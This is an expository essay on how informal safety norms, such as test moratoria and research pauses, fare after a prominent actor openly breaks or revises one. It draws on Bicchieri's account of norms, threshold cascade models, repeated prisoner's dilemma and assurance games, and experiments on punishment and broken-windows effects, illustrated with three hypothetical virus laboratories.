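# What happens to informal safety norms after a prominent actor openly breaks one

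## What an informal safety norm is and what counts as openly breaking one

An informal safety norm is a shared expectation that those able to carry out a dangerous activity will refrain from it or take precautions, although no law punishes them if they do not. Such a norm can be a moratorium on weapons tests, a pause in a line of research, or a company's published promise about how it will handle a risky product. People rely on these norms where governments have not agreed on a law or the activity is too new to have one.

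Sometimes a leading party openly breaks or withdraws from an informal safety norm. In 1961 the Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing after a pause of almost three years that it had shared with the United States and Britain. In 2026 the AI company Anthropic revised its own promise to pause. The other parties may soon follow such a departure, which ends the norm, or they may protest but keep observing the norm, so that it survives. Explaining why the outcomes differ requires first defining what such a norm consists of and which acts count as breaking it.

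Suppose that only three laboratories, Alder, Birch and Cedar, can make a bird-flu virus that spreads easily between mammals. Each has publicly promised not to make it for two years while they write a common containment standard. The only exception is that a laboratory may go ahead, after thirty days' notice, if a natural outbreak makes the work necessary for a vaccine. No country has outlawed the experiment. Each laboratory would gain most by being the only one to do it, but would prefer that none of them do it rather than all three.

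### Why anyone keeps a rule that no law enforces

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri offers an influential explanation of why Birch would hold off in "The Rules We Live By", the opening chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*. By her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to the situation, and would prefer to follow it provided that they expect enough others to follow it (an empirical expectation) and believe that enough others think they ought to follow it too (a normative expectation). Some people also need to believe that others may punish them for breaking it.

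Bicchieri uses the prisoner's dilemma to show how the conditions work. In this game, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3; if both defect, each gets 1; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Someone who cares only about these payoffs will defect whatever the other player does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A norm follower ranks mutual cooperation first, then mutual defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and cooperating alone last, so their best move is always to match the other player. Two norm followers can therefore settle into mutual cooperation or mutual defection, depending only on what they believe about each other. When the expectation of cooperation fails, Bicchieri writes, a person "will revert to playing the original game".

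Someone who behaves like this is a conditional cooperator, and that condition distinguishes a norm from a habit, a law or a private policy, each of which can look like a norm from outside. A habit does not depend on other people. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not she expects anyone else to. A law is an explicit rule with formal penalties. A private policy is a rule that an actor would keep even if everyone else dropped it, and its closest equivalent in Bicchieri's work is the moral norm. Bicchieri (2014) points out in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that "nobody else pays" is a reasonable excuse for not paying one's dues, while no one accepts "the other soldiers did it" as an excuse for murder. If Cedar thinks the flu experiment is simply wrong, it has a private policy that happens to coincide with the norm. An observer cannot tell Cedar's motive from Birch's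 as long as all three laboratories hold off, but a breach by Alder would reveal it.

Informal safety norms fit this account with one adjustment. Bicchieri describes social norms as often unspoken, with no clear starting date, whereas a moratorium or a company policy usually has a text and an announcement date. It is informal because it carries no formal penalty. The text becomes important later because the parties can interpret it, amend it and find exceptions in it.

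Her definition also leaves open how many followers are "enough". She treats the amount of deviance people will tolerate as an empirical question, and allows each person a different threshold. A few cheats may not trouble anyone in a large population, but she expects nearly every member of a small group to be a conditional follower. Safety norms often bind very few parties, and Alder's departure, for example, removes a third of the population.

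Lahno (2016), in *Norms as Equilibria*, surveyed theories that explain norms by rational choice, counted Bicchieri's among the most sophisticated, and concluded that such theories cannot in principle fully explain the "ought" in a norm or its power to move people. The objection has some force. Bicchieri's account, which relies on expectations and preferences, predicts fairly well that Birch will reconsider once it stops trusting Alder. It explains less well why Cedar might think Alder did wrong and give up money or goodwill to make Alder regret it. Other definitions make that reaction central. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* describes norms as a group's rules about what is allowed, required or forbidden, which social sanctions typically maintain. In international relations, the usual definition comes from Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International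 Norm Dynamics and Political Change*: a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Tracking how a breach affects a norm means watching both what the parties expect of each other and what they condemn.

### Five ways of departing from a norm

If Alder makes the virus in secret, the world is more dangerous, but Birch and Cedar still expect restraint and so keep practising it. Bicchieri suggests that norms about private behaviour may last longer than others for this reason, and may then decay very quickly once people learn how much cheating there has been. Diekmann, Przepiorka and Rauhut (2015), in *Lifting the veil of ignorance*, found a similar effect on a small scale. People who learned that others had lied about a die throw became more likely to lie themselves.

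Governments sometimes hide violations of a rule because publicity could weaken it. *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (Carnegie and Carson, 2018) argues that this can happen in two ways. States that learn many others are cheating expect less disgrace for doing the same, and a state that learns of a neighbour's violation may be frightened into responding in kind. Carnegie and Carson conclude from declassified documents that American leaders hid what they knew about other countries' nuclear programmes when they thought the progress was irreversible and likely to prompt imitation, and otherwise shared it to reassure other states and organise punishment. However, frequent concealment also weakens confidence that anyone enforces the rule.

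A breach is open when the other parties can all see it and each knows that the others have seen it. Suppose Alder presents its new virus at a conference, with Birch and Cedar in the audience. If only Birch had found out, it could have kept quiet and hoped that Cedar would continue to hold off. After the conference, Birch has to consider both Alder's virus and what Cedar might now do, and Cedar has to consider the same about Birch.

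Suppose instead that Alder has made nothing but publishes a new policy that omits the promise, which is a public revision. Alder is being more considerate than if it had committed a breach, because it warns Birch and Cedar before they are the only ones holding off. But their expectation that Alder will refrain still falls on the day of the announcement, so a purely conditional cooperator has much the same reason to stop refraining as after a breach. It is harder to say whether Alder has done anything wrong.

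International lawyers have faced a similar problem with states. Under the guiding principles in the International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), a state's public declaration can create a legal obligation if it shows a will to be bound, and the state may not then revoke the declaration arbitrarily. One example is France's 1974 declarations that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on any terms about revocation in the declaration, how far others have relied on it, and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

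Few informal promises would meet the legal threshold. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment in *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, a case between Nicaragua and the United States, treated Nicaragua's plan to hold free elections as "an essentially political pledge" without legal force, and a laboratory or a company is not a state in any case. The Commission's considerations are still useful as questions the other parties can ask about a revision. If Alder's promise allowed for amendment, nobody had yet turned down work because of it, and a new vaccine had removed most of the danger, the revision is routine. If Birch had dismissed a research team in reliance on the promise and only Alder's ambitions had changed, the revision seems to differ from an open breach only in that Alder gave notice.

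In a fourth case, an outbreak occurs, and Alder gives thirty days' notice and starts work under the exception. The International Court of Justice dealt with a clause of this type in the same judgment. A 1956 treaty between the two countries did not preclude measures necessary to protect essential security interests, and the Court reasoned that an act a treaty expressly permits cannot breach that treaty. But it reserved for itself the question of whether the American measures had been necessary. Birch and Cedar have no court, so they must judge for themselves whether the outbreak is real and the work is needed for a vaccine. If either condition fails, Alder has openly breached the norm despite citing the exception. Even an honest use of the exception may lead the others to conclude that the norm restrains less than they had supposed.

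Finally, the containment standard may be finished when the two years end, and all three laboratories then resume their experiments without breaking the norm. The pause would have achieved what the parties wanted, so a later rise in the number of experiments would not be evidence that the norm had decayed.

A party that departs from a norm has reason to pick the mildest of these descriptions. The text of the promise and what the others expected the week before are a better guide than the party's own label. Its stated reasons still matter, because they show what it is disputing. Alder may contest only the norm's application, by saying that sick poultry count as an outbreak, or it may contest the norm's validity, by saying that the pause was a mistake from the start. *International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) found that norms tend to weaken when challengers contest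 their validity, and stay robust when the dispute is over application and does not become permanent.

### Collapse, erosion, recovery and replacement

A breach can lead to one of four outcomes for the norm. These outcomes differ partly in how the parties act and partly in how they treat those who do not comply.

| Outcome | What most parties do | How they treat non-compliance | In the flu case |
|---|---|---|---|
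| Collapse | Stop complying | As normal; no one apologises or objects | All three make the virus and publish openly |
| Erosion | Comply less often, or with a weaker rule | As wrong in principle, with more excuses | The pause survives, but "outbreak" comes to include a few sick chickens |
| Recovery | Return to about the earlier level of compliance | As wrong, about as strongly as before | Birch and Cedar hold off and Alder stops |
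| Replacement | Comply with a treaty, law or other binding rule | As an offence with a formal penalty | Governments license the work and prosecute anyone without a licence |

Panke and Petersohn (2016), in *Norm challenges and norm death*, distinguish similarly between challenges that abolish a norm and challenges that only limit it. Whether a norm seems to have collapsed also depends on when someone looks. Birch may resume work in alarm right after Alder's breach, then stop again a year later. Someone who stopped watching after six months would report that the norm had collapsed.

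Counting violations can't establish whether a norm exists, because a norm can be violated many times while nearly everyone, violators included, still treats it as binding. Under Bicchieri's definition, a norm exists if enough people would follow it given the right expectations, even if those expectations have failed and nobody follows it now. Finnemore and Sikkink also separate a norm's existence from conduct, and look for evidence of it in the justifications that states offer. When the United States explained why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in Korea, the explanation was evidence of a norm against mines, since without one there would have been nothing to explain.

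Scholars disagree about whether certain norms have died. *Why norms rarely die* lists several that others had pronounced dead or dying, including the bans on torture, mercenaries and unrestricted submarine warfare. It argues that all of them are alive, because norms persist even as compliance fluctuates and interpretations shift. Panke and Petersohn had pronounced two of these norms dead. Part of the disagreement is over how to measure a norm's strength. According to *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (2025), researchers have variously used legal standing, compliance and implementation, and "concordance", roughly how far actors affirm the norm in what they say.

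Excuses are weak evidence that a norm survives because they are easy to make. If any excuse counted, it would be almost impossible to conclude that a norm had ended. Bicchieri notes that people may endorse a rule in public while many of them ignore it in private. Compliance can also mislead, since the absence of a forbidden act proves little when nobody wanted to commit it. Stronger evidence comes from actors who give something up to follow or enforce the norm. If Cedar turns down a grant for the forbidden experiment, or refuses to share samples with Alder until Alder stops, the norm still influences Cedar, however many violations have occurred.

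### What makes an actor prominent

Finnemore and Sikkink observe that some states matter more than others to whether a norm takes hold. Some are critical because the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them, as France and Britain were to the campaign to ban land mines because they produced them. Others matter because of their moral stature, which is why South Africa's support for the ban under Nelson Mandela was influential well beyond its own region. Their account of how norms begin suggests that an actor can also matter because it founded the norm. They call founders "norm entrepreneurs" and give the example of Henry Dunant, a Genevan banker who campaigned after the battle of Solferino in 1859 for armies to treat the wounded and their medics as neutral.

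All of this concerns how norms spread. One can reasonably infer that the actors who matter most to a norm's spread also do the most harm when they abandon it, but Finnemore and Sikkink give a reason for caution. The United States at first supported the ban on land mines and then refused to join the treaty, and the norm spread anyway.

A breach would also do different damage depending on whether Alder is prominent for its capability or its standing. If Alder is the most capable of the three laboratories, its breach creates much of the danger that the pause existed to prevent, and Birch may feel that it must catch up in self-defence. If Alder wrote the pause and persuaded the others to join, its breach affects their normative expectations more. Birch can expect less blame for dropping a rule that its strongest advocate no longer keeps, and may wonder whether the argument for the rule was ever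 sound. Neither effect requires fame, and a fourth laboratory that no one had heard of would become a prominent actor once it learned to make the virus.

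## How one breach can bring down a norm in models of cooperation

In Bicchieri's account, followers of a norm can differ in their tolerance for breaches. One laboratory may abandon the norm at the first sign of cheating while another complies until nearly everyone else has stopped, so the norm's survival depends on how each departure affects the remaining followers. Three simple models of this process base an actor's decision on different factors: how many others have already stopped complying, the losses retaliation would bring, or how much the actor trusts the rest to keep complying.

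### How a breach spreads from one actor to another

Suppose three more laboratories, Dogwood, Elm and Fir, learn to make the virus and join the pause. Each of the six has a threshold, which is the number of others it would have to see break the norm before it did the same. Alder's threshold is 0, so it will make the virus even if nobody else has. Birch's is 1, Cedar's 2, Dogwood's 3, Elm's 4 and Fir's 5. Alder makes the virus first. Birch follows after seeing that one breach, Cedar follows after seeing two, and so on until all six have made it.

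If Birch's threshold were 2 instead of 1 and nothing else changed, Alder would still make the virus, but no laboratory would be willing to be the second to break the norm. The norm would survive with a single violator.

The example is a small version of one in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), where 100 people in a square have thresholds for joining a riot that run from 0 to 99. All of them riot, but if someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, only one person does. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the crowds differ by one person.

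Raising Birch's threshold prevents the collapse, but it moves the average of the six only from 2.5 to about 2.7. A norm can even survive in a group that is, on average, quicker to give up than the original six. If Alder's threshold is 0 and the other five laboratories all have a threshold of 2, the average is below 1.7, yet the norm survives Alder's breach. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the exact condition for a breach to spread to everyone. For every number L from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than L actors must have a threshold of L or lower. With Birch at 2, the condition fails at L = 1, because only Alder has a threshold of 1 or lower.

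Granovetter found the same sensitivity in a more realistic crowd, where thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. As he widened the spread while keeping the average fixed, the number of rioters rose gradually to about six, then jumped to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of roughly 12.2. A survey showing that most laboratories were strongly committed to a pause would therefore be of little help in predicting whether the pause could survive a breach. It would be more useful to know which laboratory is most likely to break the pause second, and how many would follow it.

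An actor with strong principles can still have a low threshold. Granovetter defines the threshold as the point at which a person thinks the benefits of joining in outweigh the drawbacks. Birch might think the experiment is wrong and still have a threshold of 1 because its funders would leave if it fell behind. A funder who promised to stay could raise Birch's threshold without changing anyone's mind about the virus.

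In the simplest version of the model, actors that abandon the norm never return to it. If they can return, a cascade can also run backwards, which Granovetter calls a reverse bandwagon. Suppose all six laboratories have made the virus and a government persuades Cedar to stop, whatever the others do. Fir sees only four others at work, below its threshold of 5, and stops. Elm then sees three and stops, and Dogwood sees two and stops. Only Alder and Birch carry on. If the government had persuaded Alder instead, all the others would have stopped too. Recovery is much harder if everyone except Alder has a threshold of 1, because each of them would keep working as long as any other laboratory did.

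### Retaliation and forgiveness

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. A laboratory may hold back, even when a breach would benefit it immediately, because the others might respond in kind. Game theorists study this with a prisoner's dilemma that the same players play repeatedly. In a version with only Alder and Birch, each decides every month whether to work on the virus. If both refrain, each gets a reward R = 3. If both work on it, each gets P = 1. If only one does, it gets the temptation payoff T = 5 and the other gets S = 0. These values are standard in this literature and make cheating a little more tempting than in Bicchieri's version.

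Suppose Birch will refrain until Alder breaks the norm, and will then work on the virus for ever. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, illustrate this strategy, known as the grim trigger, with the same four payoffs. Whether it deters Alder depends on a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much next month's payoff counts today. It can stand for impatience, or for the chance that there will be a next month at all. If Alder refrains for good, the total value to it is

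R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

If Alder breaks the norm now, it gets T once and P in every later month:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Refraining is at least as good when R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.9, refraining is worth 30 to Alder and breaking the norm is worth 14. At δ = 0.3, refraining is worth about 4.3 and breaking the norm about 5.4, so the threat doesn't deter Alder. Even when δ is above one half, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. If Alder expects Birch to work on the virus every month regardless of what Alder does, Alder's best reply is to do the same, however much it cares about the future.

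As long as the threat of retaliation deters breaches and nobody makes mistakes, Birch never has to carry it out. But a technician may make the virus by accident, or Birch may mistake vaccine work for the forbidden experiment. If each laboratory has a 1 per cent chance every month of breaking the norm by accident or appearing to break it, permanent retaliation will more likely than not end the norm within three years.

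Tit-for-tat is milder. A player who follows it cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It won both computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, but it handles errors badly. Suppose both laboratories play tit-for-tat and Alder breaks the norm by mistake in March. In April, Birch copies the breach, while Alder copies Birch's restraint in March. They swap roles in May and keep alternating, averaging 2.5 each instead of 3. Later mistakes can lead both to break the norm at once or return both to restraint. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, even a small error rate lowers the average over a long game to (R + P + S + T)/4, or 2.25, which is what they would get if each chose by coin toss.

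One remedy is for Birch to overlook some breaches at random. If Birch forgives with probability g, Alder gains 2 this month from a single deliberate breach (5 instead of 3) and loses 3 next month with probability 1 − g. Alder does not benefit from the breach when 3δ(1 − g) ≥ 2. With g = 0 (ordinary tit-for-tat), δ must be at least two-thirds. If Birch forgives a third of breaches, Alder has no reason to cheat only if it values the future as highly as the present, so a third is the most Birch can safely forgive. A formula credited to Molander in the encyclopedia also gives a third, although the entry states 25 per cent for these payoffs.

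| Strategy | Lowest δ at which it deters a deliberate breach | What follows one accidental breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent retaliation | 0.50 | The norm ends for good |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.67 | The two take turns breaking the norm until another error |
| Tit-for-tat, forgiving a quarter of breaches | 0.89 | About three retaliations on average, then restraint |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 0.67 | One retaliation, then restraint |
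| Tit-for-two-tats | None | No retaliation |

A contrite player knows when it was at fault and accepts retaliation without answering it. If Alder had been contrite, it would have refrained in May and the quarrel would have ended. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* found that generosity is highly effective against players who have not adapted to errors, while contrition restores cooperation faster among players who have. Tit-for-two-tats retaliates only after two breaches in a row, so a cynical rival can break the norm every second month without facing retaliation. In laboratory experiments where moves were sometimes changed by error, though, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber found that the players who earned most did not retaliate after a first defection (*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*).

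Another weakness of tit-for-tat is that the wronged player can be better off not retaliating. After Alder's slip in March, Birch gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on if it retaliates, and 3 every month if it lets the matter drop. Letting it drop is better whenever δ is above two-thirds, which is exactly when tit-for-tat is supposed to deter breaches. Alder may notice that Birch would rather not retaliate. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues propose a similar strategy that players do have reason to carry through.

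To restore compliance, the party at fault should accept a limited penalty without retaliating, and the others should stop once they have imposed it. It also helps if everyone can tell an accidental breach from a deliberate one. In experiments by Rand and Fudenberg, players who could see each other's intentions cooperated about as much as players in games without errors. The case for leniency is therefore stronger when Alder has stretched a disputed exception than when it has published a policy withdrawing its promise, because a published withdrawal leaves little doubt about Alder's intent.

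Retaliation also works less well in a group than between two players. If Birch responds to Alder's breach by making the virus too, it punishes Cedar as much as Alder, and Cedar may count Birch as a second violator. A penalty that affects only Alder, such as refusing to share samples with it, avoids these problems, but Birch bears the burden of imposing it while Cedar benefits without contributing.

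### How much confidence a norm needs

Even when retaliation could sustain restraint, each laboratory has to guess whether the other will show restraint. Suppose Alder and Birch each choose between following the grim trigger and making the virus every month. At δ = 0.75, each gets 12 if both follow the trigger and 4 if both always make the virus. If only one follows the trigger, it gets 3 and the other gets 8. Alder therefore does best by making the same choice as Birch, and should follow the trigger if it thinks there is at least a one in five chance that Birch will too. The required chance rises to one in two at δ = 0.6, and at δ = 0.5 Alder would have to be certain.

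In an assurance game, or stag hunt, each player prefers to comply if the others do. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story in which two hunters can catch a stag together, but either can desert the other to catch a hare alone. Bicchieri's norm followers, who always want to match the other player, are in a game of this kind even if they meet only once. In the *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry's version, each hunter gets 4 if they catch a stag together, 3 for catching a hare whatever the other does, and 0 for waiting for the stag alone.

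Suppose Birch and Cedar face these payoffs, with restraint equivalent to hunting the stag. If Birch thinks Cedar will refrain with probability p, its expected payoff is 4p from refraining and 3 from making the virus. Birch should therefore keep refraining only if p is at least three-quarters. If Birch had no idea what Cedar would do, and so set p at one half, it would make the virus, even though both laboratories would be better off if neither did.

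If a single defector would spoil the result, the confidence Birch needs in each of the other laboratories rises steeply with their number. With five others that decide independently, Birch needs to be about 94 per cent confident that each will refrain to reach the required 75 per cent chance that all five will.

A breach can lower Birch's confidence that Cedar will refrain and raise the confidence Birch needs to refrain itself. Suppose Birch starts out 80 per cent sure that Cedar will refrain, and Alder's virus makes the world so dangerous that joint restraint by Birch and Cedar is worth only 3.5. Birch now needs to be about 86 per cent sure, so it stops refraining even if its opinion of Cedar has not changed. A breach by a highly capable laboratory can push the value of joint restraint below 3, and then Birch would not want to refrain even if it were certain that Cedar would.

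Birch and Cedar can recover without punishment, because neither wants to cheat a partner who complies. They need a reason to believe each other. If Cedar visibly refrains first, Birch's best reply is to refrain as well, and Cedar can work this out in advance. According to the encyclopedia, taking turns in this way solves the assurance game but not a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which the second player would still gain by cheating. Going first is therefore risky for Cedar if it has misjudged what Birch wants. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested political scientist Andrew Kydd's model of mistrust between states, describe an argument that well-meaning states can find gestures that give up enough to be believed but not so much that they are too dangerous to try. For example, Cedar might let Birch inspect one building before offering to open them all.

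Players don't always need reassurance from everyone. De Jaegher's *Endogenous thresholds and assurance networks in collective action* combines the assurance game with unequal thresholds and lets players choose whom to seek assurance from. In some equilibria, but not all, players pair off with others who have the same threshold.

### Why a public breach does more than a secret one

The assurance game also explains why it matters who knows about a breach. With the same payoffs of 4, 3 and 0, suppose Birch is unsure what kind of laboratory Cedar is. Birch sees a 50 per cent chance that Cedar will refrain from making the virus whatever happens, a 45 per cent chance that it will refrain as long as it expects Birch to, and a 5 per cent chance that it will make the virus anyway. Before any breach, Birch can be 95 per cent confident that Cedar will refrain.

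Alder then presents its virus at a conference. If Cedar is the conditional kind, it may stop trusting Birch to refrain. If Birch thinks a conditional Cedar is as likely as not to do so, its confidence that Cedar will refrain drops to 72.5 per cent (50 plus 22.5), and Birch stops refraining. Cedar may reason the same way about Birch. If so, both laboratories will make the virus even though they would rather refrain.

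Suppose instead that Birch and Cedar had each learned of Alder's virus privately, and each believed that the other had not. Birch would expect a conditional Cedar to carry on as before, so its confidence would stay at 95 per cent, and so would Cedar's. The norm would hold even though both knew about the breach. If Alder then confirmed the rumour at a conference, neither would learn anything new about the virus, but the norm could still collapse because the breach would now be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on.

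The later steps in that chain matter too. If Birch found out that Cedar knew of the breach, but Cedar still thought Birch did not, Cedar would have no reason to expect Birch to act differently, so Birch could keep relying on Cedar. A secret breach can still do some harm, since Alder may have seemed just as committed as Cedar does.

Silence about a suspected breach can also do harm when no breach occurred. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, conclude that public misperceptions eventually lead to cooperation, while private ones lead to conflict traps. A plausible reason is that if Birch wrongly suspects Cedar and says nothing, Cedar will see Birch's defensive measures as unprovoked aggression. If both know what Birch thought it saw, Cedar can make allowances and perhaps correct the error.

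### Few actors, unequal actors and prizes won once

These models are easiest to trust when a large group of similar people repeatedly faces the same choice, which is rarely the case with dangerous technologies.

Cascades are harder to predict in small groups. Macy and Evtushenko replaced Granovetter's exact thresholds with approximate ones, so that people sometimes acted slightly too early or too late. In groups of 100 at the critical spread, exact thresholds had produced a full cascade about a quarter of the time. With a little randomness, every group of 100 reached one within 25 rounds, because chance acts bridged the gaps between thresholds. Groups of ten remained almost as unpredictable as before, since they had wider gaps and fewer chance acts to bridge them. When only a few laboratories or companies matter, the same breach could plausibly end one norm and leave a similar one intact,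 so a single historical case is weak evidence about the next.

A prominent actor's breach can spread across a gap in thresholds that would stop an ordinary one. Granovetter let the conduct of friends count for more than that of strangers, and a prominent actor's conduct can be weighted in the same way. In the example of six laboratories where Birch's threshold is 2, Alder's breach went no further. If the others count Alder's breach as two, Birch and Cedar follow at once, then Dogwood and Elm, and finally Fir. A powerful actor may also have less to fear from retaliation. If Alder is strong enough to get 2.5 a month after the norm breaks down, instead of 1, the minimum discount factor needed to deter it rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

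The stakes can change while the norm is in force. If a new use for the virus raises the temptation payoff from 5 to 21, δ must be at least 0.9 for restraint to hold. The value of the future can also fall. Once both laboratories know which month will be the last, neither has a reason to refrain in that month, so neither can reward restraint in the month before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier month. According to the encyclopedia, real people seldom reason this way and usually cooperate until near the end. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), people played against a computer that they knew would retaliate for ever, and only 1 to 3 per cent behaved exactly as the theory predicts.

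The threat of retaliation deters least when a breach can win a prize that is available only once. Suppose the first laboratory to make the virus gets a patent worth at least 3 a month forever, whatever its rivals do afterwards. Birch's retaliation then leaves Alder no worse off than continued restraint would have, so no discount factor below 1 is high enough to deter the breach. Forgiveness also achieves little, because Alder can return to the pause and keep the patent. Nuclear testing is closer to the repeated game, since a state that has tested once usually wants to test again and would still prefer its rivals not to.

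## What experiments show about people who see a rule broken

Models of cascades and retaliation assume that conditional cooperators exist but don't explain why a breach changes their behavior. It might make compliance less beneficial, or it might make breaking the rule look acceptable. Economists and psychologists have studied both possibilities by letting people see others break a rule and recording what the observers do next.

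### How common conditional cooperators are

In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common project that benefits everyone. *Are people conditionally cooperative?* (Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr, 2001) used a version with four players who each start with 20 tokens. Every token contributed pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so the group receives 1.6 but the contributor gets back only 0.4. A player therefore earns most by contributing nothing, whatever the others do. But if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 32 tokens instead of 20.

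The 44 participants, all students in Zurich, played once and anonymously, so none could gain by building a reputation. Each filled in a table stating how much they would give for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20. A die throw then picked one person in each group, and that person's table determined their actual contribution. Because anyone could be picked, everyone had a reason to answer honestly.

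Half of the students (22) were conditional cooperators, who gave more when others gave more. Another 13 gave nothing, regardless of what the others did. Six roughly matched the others up to 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, and the last three fitted none of these patterns. The conditional cooperators favoured themselves a little. Only about 12 per cent of the entries in their tables were higher than what the others were giving.

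Cooperation can break down in a group like this even though most members are willing to cooperate. Suppose one member never contributes, and the other three each give the average of what their three fellow members gave in the previous round. If the three begin at 12 tokens, each sees an average of 8 (12, 12 and 0), so each gives 8 next time, then 5.3, then 3.6. Their contributions fall because they match what they see, without the free rider having convinced them that contributing is pointless or wrong. Real conditional cooperators tend to give slightly less than the others, so their contributions would fall faster. About three-quarters of the possible groups of four from these 44 students would contain at least one free rider.

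Contributions decline gradually because a player can give one token less. A laboratory either makes a virus or doesn't, so the same motives could keep it fully compliant until it reaches its threshold and then lead it to stop complying abruptly.

### What punishment changes

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) had 112 students play a public goods game for ten rounds with punishment and ten without. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member of their group had contributed and could then assign penalty points. Each point took away a tenth of the target's earnings for that round. The punisher paid 1 token for one point, 4 tokens for three points and 30 tokens for ten points.

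In groups that stayed together, contributions averaged 7.5 tokens without punishment and 17 with it. By the last round, the averages were 3.2 without punishment and 18.2 with it. When the researchers reshuffled the groups every round, punishment raised the average less, from 3.7 tokens to 11.5. Someone who cares only about money would never pay to punish a stranger, and if everyone had expected that, the penalty points would have made no difference.

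Players punished others more heavily the further their contributions fell below the average. In the stable groups, those who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, enough to take about two-thirds of their earnings. There were 125 cases in these groups of a player holding something back and being punished, and in 89 per cent of them the player gave more in the next round.

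Contributions fell once punishment was removed, however. Four of the stable groups played with punishment first. They contributed an average of about 18 tokens in their last round with it, then about 7 over the ten rounds without it. Near-total compliance is therefore poor evidence that people would follow a norm without enforcement. Cooperation usually breaks down in this game when there is no punishment. In a survey of 12 such experiments that Fehr and Gächter cite, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants gave nothing in the final round.

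Punishment also left groups poorer at first, because both the punisher and the target lost tokens. From the fourth round onwards, the stable groups were better off with punishment than without it, by about 20 per cent in the last round. A few players punished people who had given more than the average, and questionnaire answers suggested that revenge was one reason.

### Small rules broken in public

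Outside the laboratory, a person who sees a broken rule often loses nothing from the breach and has no one to punish. Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg (2008), in *The Spreading of Disorder*, created such situations in the Dutch city of Groningen and watched passers-by who did not know they were in an experiment. In an alley where people parked bicycles, for example, the researchers hung a flyer on each handlebar and counted how many cyclists dropped it or left it on someone else's bicycle. A sign in the alley banned graffiti, but the walls were clean only on some days and covered in graffiti on others.

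| Rule that others had kept or broken | What the researchers counted | Share when others had kept the rule | Share when others had broken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graffiti in the alley | Littering | 33% | 69% |
| No bicycles locked to a fence | Trespassing through a gap in the fence | 27% | 82% |
| Return shopping trolleys | Littering | 30% | 58% |
| No fireworks before New Year's Eve | Littering | 52% | 80% |
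| No graffiti on a mailbox | Stealing an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 27% |
| No litter around a mailbox | Stealing an envelope containing €5 | 13% | 25% |

Each row compares between 93 and 154 people or small groups. People always broke a different rule from the one they had seen broken, so they were not simply copying. Keizer and colleagues suggest that signs of misconduct weaken people's general concern to act properly, and that they then act more out of convenience or greed. If laboratories behaved the same way, one laboratory's breach of a research pause could make others more careless about unrelated rules, such as those for handling waste.

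Later work gives reason to doubt the size of these effects. *Broken windows, mediocre methods, and substandard statistics* (2014) criticised the experiments' design and analysis. Volker (2017), in *Revisiting Broken Windows*, repeated and extended the experiments on a much larger scale, with 84 field experiments and 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods. Signs of disorder had a smaller effect than the original results suggested, and the effect varied with the neighbourhood and the person. Other researchers repeated the envelope test and again found more theft amid disorder when the envelope held €5, but not when it held €100.

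Evidence from finance suggests that bad examples can matter even when more is at stake than in that last result. *How one shady employee can poison the workplace* (Ben-Achour, 2018) describes research by Will Gerken of the University of Kentucky and his colleagues on what happened when someone with a record of misconduct joined a new team. Misconduct could spread to the new co-workers, although their jobs were presumably worth far more to them than €100. Unlike passers-by, co-workers know the person who broke the rule.

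### Whether the violator is one of us

Gino, Ayal and Ariely (2009), in *Contagion and differentiation in unethical behavior*, tested whether it matters who breaks the rule. An accomplice of the researchers finished a task impossibly quickly and left the room with the maximum reward, so the participants could tell he had cheated. They cheated more when he seemed to belong to their own group, and less when he seemed to belong to a rival one. Participants apparently took cheating by a member of their own group as a sign that the group allowed it, but wanted to distance themselves from an outsider who cheated.

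This result needs more caution than most because Gino has since been accused of falsifying data in other papers, which she denies. After the accusations, her co-authors began the Many Co-Authors project, which includes *Living #135*, a public record of where the data in this paper came from.

*Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2022) provides separate evidence that closeness matters. The experiment ran 52 sessions with 12 to 18 people in each. Participants repeatedly chose whether to add money to a donation or take money from it, and could see what some of their peers had done. They regarded giving as appropriate and taking as inappropriate. A peer's choice had no effect on anyone else's earnings, so nobody needed to take money to protect their own.

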